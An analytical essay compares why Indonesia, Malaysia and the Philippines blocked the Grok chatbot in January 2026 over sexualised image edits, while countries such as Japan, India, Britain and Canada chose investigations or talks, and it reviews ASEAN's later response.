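Japan got much less from the company. On 9 January its Cabinet Office summoned representatives of X's Japanese subsidiary, asked for improvements and handed over written questions. A week later the minister, Kimi Onoda, said X had not replied. She suggested the government might issue "administrative guidance", which is non-binding advice. Japan's AI Promotion Act relies on voluntary cooperation and sets no penalties.

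Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 10 January that the country was not considering a ban on X. Such a ban would have gone further than Indonesia's block of Grok that day, but Canada did not block Grok either. Its privacy regulator investigated the companies instead.

Singapore's media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, said on 20 January that it was in talks with X (Koh, 2026, *S'pore in talks with X*). Singapore's Code of Practice for Online Safety already required X to curb harmful content. The regulator also said that X had taken steps to stop Grok from producing harmful pictures. X had announced its ban on edits on 14 January, so Singapore had a weaker public case for a block than Indonesia had on 10 January.

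### Religion and moral conservatism

Indonesia and Malaysia have Muslim majorities, and most people in the Philippines are Catholic. Trajano argues that religious conservatism is not enough to explain the blocks, because other conservative or religious societies faced similar harm and did not act as aggressively against Grok.

Trajano doesn't name those societies, but Turkey is a good example. It has a Muslim majority, and Turkish was one of the most common languages in posts that tagged Grok. The authorities knew about the chatbot because a Turkish court had ordered a block on some of its posts six months earlier. Yet there are no reports that Turkey blocked Grok in January 2026, or that Brunei, a conservative Muslim monarchy that borders Malaysia, did.

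These examples suggest that religion alone does not lead a government to block Grok, but it may still have made a block more likely. *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI* (Ang, 2026) reports that both countries have strict rules against online pornography. Indonesia has used its 2008 Pornography Act to charge Indonesian and foreign creators on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for adult material. Shareef, a former minister of state in the Maldives, thinks anti-pornography laws gave the two governments additional legal grounds to act quickly.

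Religion could have had an indirect effect, because years of concern about pornography led to laws and blocking systems that officials could then use against Grok. If so, religious conservatism and experience with blocking are parts of the same explanation.

Trajano also argues that the three governments acted on concerns about safety, rights and the responsibilities of platforms, not morality. The evidence for this is mixed. *Indonesia among first to restrict access to Grok* (Carmona, 2026) reports that Indonesia's communications ministry, Komdigi, said manipulating people's photos went beyond morality. But Malaysia's regulator, the MCMC, complained of "obscene" and "indecent" images as well as non-consensual ones. Public statements are also weak evidence of motive, because an argument about consent is likely to win more support abroad than one about decency.

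### Politics and reputation

Trajano offers an alternative explanation with three parts: political incentives, experience with controlling platforms, and concern for international reputation. Experience is the easiest to support, because all three governments had previously restricted online services or content, for example over pornography, gambling or the sale of illegal goods. Trajano gives little detail about the other two, but each country had plausible reasons to want to look active:

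- In Indonesia, the victims included members of a famous girl group.
- Malaysia's Online Safety Act had come into force on 1 January, so doing nothing about a major scandal days later would have been embarrassing.
- The Philippines chaired ASEAN in 2026, and its technology secretary, Henry Aguda, suggested that xAI could use the country as a reference elsewhere.

Political pressure can explain why a government wanted to act, but not why it chose a block. Politicians in other countries had similar incentives. British Prime Minister Keir Starmer called the images "disgusting", and French ministers called them "manifestly illegal".

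Trajano's commentary also wrongly refers to a dispute between the United States and the United Kingdom over "the latter's banning of Grok". Britain considered a ban but chose an inquiry instead. The original version, the Lowy Institute's *What the Grok bans in Southeast Asia tell us about AI governance*, mentions only a row "over banning Grok", so the mistake entered when the article was adapted for republication.

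### Quick powers and weak alternatives

Officials in Indonesia and Malaysia could order a block without a judge's approval. Philippine officials also ordered one without a judge, but on a weaker legal basis. Indonesia blocked Grok three days after a public warning, and the Philippines did so one day after announcing its block. In Britain, Ofcom would have had to find a breach and then persuade a court before Grok could be blocked.

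Officials in the three countries can order blocks without first going to court. This speed helps explain why they acted before Britain, but not why they acted before India or Singapore, where officials have the same power. India blocked TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020.

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines may have acted first because they had no better way to influence Musk's companies. Britain could threaten X with a fine based on its worldwide revenue, and French investigators could search an X office. Two Democratic state attorneys general in the United States could sue the companies in their home country for harming consumers, as AsiaOne reported in November.

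Malaysia's Online Safety Act did not yet apply to X, and a lawsuit against a foreign company could have taken years. Philippine officials cited laws whose penalties depended on criminal convictions. Indonesia's ministry could impose fines but might have had trouble collecting them from an American company that refused to pay. No publicly available figures appear to exist for X's staff or offices in the three countries, so it is hard to judge how much pressure local authorities could have applied directly.

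A block did not require the companies' cooperation, and officials could then offer to restore access in return for changes to Grok.

Indonesia's conduct fits this explanation well. *Indonesia takes hard line against Elon Musk over deepfakes* (Tanamal, 2026) reports that Komdigi had met representatives of X by 13 January, three days into the block. The representatives promised to prevent people from using Grok to produce pornography and to act against accounts that broke the rules. Komdigi still kept Grok blocked for another 19 days and got a written commitment. If it had wanted only a public gesture, it could have accepted the earlier promise and ended the block.

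Japan and Canada do not fully fit this explanation. Japan's AI law had no penalties, and Canada's privacy regulator could not force the companies to accept its recommendations, yet neither country blocked Grok. Japan's position in mid-January was in some ways worse than Malaysia's had been, since X had at least answered the MCMC. But Japan's AI law did not give ministers a quick way to cut off a service, and they may also have been less willing to do so.

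Quick blocking powers and weak alternatives to blocking together fit the evidence better than either factor alone. India had the power to block Grok but got assurances without using it. Singapore had an online safety code that covered X, and its regulator spoke publicly only after X had announced new restrictions.

### The low cost of blocking Grok

The three governments left X open, so X's millions of users there lost little that they used every day. Aguda had called Grok's use in the Philippines small, but there appear to be no public figures for Grok users in any of the three countries, so it is unclear how many people the blocks affected.

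Indonesia also had little investment from Musk to lose. Tanamal reported for The Jakarta Post that its government had spent years trying to attract him. It proposed tax breaks and nickel mining concessions for electric car batteries, and offered possible sites for an AI centre in Bali and a SpaceX spaceport in Biak, Papua. Many Indonesians criticised this as an "unhealthy obsession" with pleasing Musk.

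Musk made no major Tesla or SpaceX investment in Indonesia, where his business was mainly the satellite internet service Starlink. Analysts saw the Grok case as a sign that the government had become more cautious about his ventures. A government that still expected a large Tesla factory might have hesitated to block Grok, though there is no direct evidence that Indonesian officials considered this.

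Having little to lose is a weak explanation for why these countries acted first, because many others would also have lost little by blocking Grok. It also makes a block less useful for bargaining, because xAI loses little too.

Shareef argues that Indonesia, with 275 million people, and Malaysia, with 34 million, were large enough to get the companies' attention. The Maldives has only about 500,000 people, so he suggests that small island states act together. Population size may explain why very small countries saw little point in a block, but it does not explain why Malaysia acted before Britain, France, Japan and Canada, which all have more people.

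### Child protection and imitation

Philippine officials emphasised the danger to children. According to Trajano, they treated Grok's ability to undress people in photos as a form of online child sexual abuse and exploitation. The Philippines has long been a centre of livestreamed child sexual abuse, often paid for by viewers abroad, and Congress passed a law against online child abuse in 2022. This history gave officials a reason to react quickly to an image generator that could sexualise children.

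The Philippine technology department, the DICT, had recorded no local cases involving Grok. Marketing-Interactive's *Philippines orders takedown of AI chatbot Grok, following Indonesia and Malaysia* reports that the department cited deepfakes of women as well as children when it asked for the block. Countries that left Grok running were also worried about children. Irish police said on 14 January that they were investigating 200 reports of images made with Grok. By March the number of investigations had risen to 244, about half of them related to child sexual abuse material.

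Malaysia blocked Grok one day after Indonesia, and the Philippines followed five days later, so the governments may have copied one another. But Malaysia's regulator, the MCMC, had sent its first notice a week before Indonesia's block and had received X Corp's second unsatisfactory reply on 9 January. It may have been about to act anyway, in which case Indonesia's example affected only the date of Malaysia's block.

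Imitation is more likely in the Philippines, which acted last, after X had announced restrictions. The head of its cybercrime centre also cited experience in other countries. Still, governments that saw the same pictures in the same week could have reached similar decisions independently. Imitation also does not explain why other neighbours, such as Singapore and Brunei, did not follow.

### What the comparison cannot separate

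The judgements in this table are rough, especially those about conservatism, which varies a great deal within each country.

| Country | Conservative about sexual material | Quick way to order a block | Strong penalty available against X | Response in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Yes | Yes | Limited | Blocked Grok on 10 January |
| Malaysia | Yes | Yes | Limited | Blocked Grok on 11 January |
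| Philippines | Yes | Yes, on a doubtful legal basis | Limited | Blocked Grok on 16 January |
| Turkey | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No block on Grok reported |
| India | Yes | Yes | Unclear | 72-hour ultimatum |
| Singapore | Partly | Yes | Some, under its online safety code | Talks with X |
| Japan | Less so | Not under its AI law | No, under its AI law | Written questions and a request for improvements |
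| Britain | Less so | No, Ofcom needed a court | Yes | Formal investigation |
| France | Less so | Unclear | Yes | Referral to prosecutors |
| Canada | Less so | Unclear | Limited | Ruled out a ban on X; privacy investigation |

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines have similar entries in every column, so comparing them cannot show which factor mattered most. All three also had experience with blocking and little to lose by blocking Grok.

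Conservatism, powers to act quickly and weak penalties were each probably not enough on their own to make a country act first. Turkey is also conservative, India and Singapore also have powers to act quickly, and Japan and Canada also have weak penalties, but none of them acted first. However, with only ten countries and so many possible explanations, it is easy to find some combination that fits.

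Child protection and imitation are especially hard to separate in the Philippines, because either could have led officials to order a fast block without any local cases. Internal records would help more than further comparisons. For example, if Malaysia's MCMC started drafting its order before 10 January, Indonesia's influence was probably small.

### Leadership or routine censorship

Trajano sees the blocks as the point when Southeast Asian governments went from adopting AI rules late to enforcing them early. The American government, by contrast, had moved in December 2025 to roll back what it called "cumbersome" AI regulation. Shareef argues that Indonesia and Malaysia showed that medium-sized countries can act decisively when a foreign platform fails to protect their citizens.

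Some researchers in the region also supported the blocks or the reasoning behind them. Iradat Wirid of the Center for Digital Society at Universitas Gadjah Mada in Indonesia called the government's decision commendable and said that Indonesia should not rely only on rules made elsewhere. Chew Han Ei of the National University of Singapore told Ang that governments were losing patience with companies that release a product first and fix it later. He said a government can legitimately consider restricting a tool whose safeguards are not credible.

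One could argue that the blocks were routine censorship. Officials used powers that they had already used against pornography and gambling sites and, in Malaysia, against news sites. None of the three governments published a standard that every AI image generator had to meet.

Few critics seem to have made this argument about the three blocks. Rogers and the free-speech group FIRE were both objecting to possible bans on X in Europe. FIRE compares X and Grok to printing presses and mobile phones, because people use all of them to communicate. The comparison suits X better than it suits Grok's image generator, which makes the pictures itself.

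The Jakarta Post's commentary, by contrast, argues that the blocks were a sign that national laws can't keep up with technology that crosses borders, and not merely censorship. This fits the evidence that governments turned to blocks because their other powers were weak, and it suggests that the blocks were more a last resort than a show of leadership.

The blocking methods were routine, but the demand behind them was less common. Governments usually order platforms to remove existing material, whereas the MCMC, Malaysia's communications regulator, wanted Grok to stop generating such material. Indonesia and Malaysia were early to use a national block to demand this kind of change from an AI company.

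No fourth country appears to have blocked Grok over these images. Authorities in Brazil, Canada and the Netherlands pressured the companies instead.

### ASEAN's response

ASEAN's digital ministers met in Hanoi on 15 and 16 January, just as the Philippines announced and imposed its block. The meeting gave them an early chance to discuss the common standards that Trajano recommended.

ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration*, which ministers adopted on 16 January, does not mention Grok or deepfakes. In it, the ministers promise to bring member states' AI policies closer together and to do more joint safety work, partly through a new ASEAN AI Safety Network. The declaration covers online scams in much more detail. Officials usually negotiate such declarations well in advance, so the omission of Grok does not prove that ministers disagreed about it.

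At the same meeting, the ministers welcomed new guidelines for regulating digital platforms. ASEAN's *Joint Media Statement* (2026) calls them "regional recommendations", so they do not bind member states. The statement does not mention Grok or deepfakes.

The chair's statement from the ASEAN summit in Cebu, in the Philippines, on 8 May says that the leaders looked forward to new regional plans against violence towards women and children, including violence "in the digital domain" (ASEAN, 2026). Such plans could cover sexual deepfakes, but the statement sets no requirements for companies that make image generators.

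In November, ASEAN members signed their first legally binding region-wide digital economy agreement, which covers data flows, digital trade and cybersecurity (Ariffin, 2026, *ASEAN members sign digital economic framework agreement*). Before the signing, the Inquirer reported that the agreement would also cover online safety and cooperation on AI. Published descriptions of it do not mention a rule on sexual deepfakes. A separate declaration that ASEAN leaders adopted that month dealt with fake job offers that lure people into trafficking and scam operations (Silvestre, 2026, *UN chief urges Asean to widen access to AI benefits*).

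ASEAN does not appear to have agreed on common safeguards for AI image generators since the blocks. Such safeguards could help protect people like the Malaysian lawyer Azira Aziz from users in other member states.
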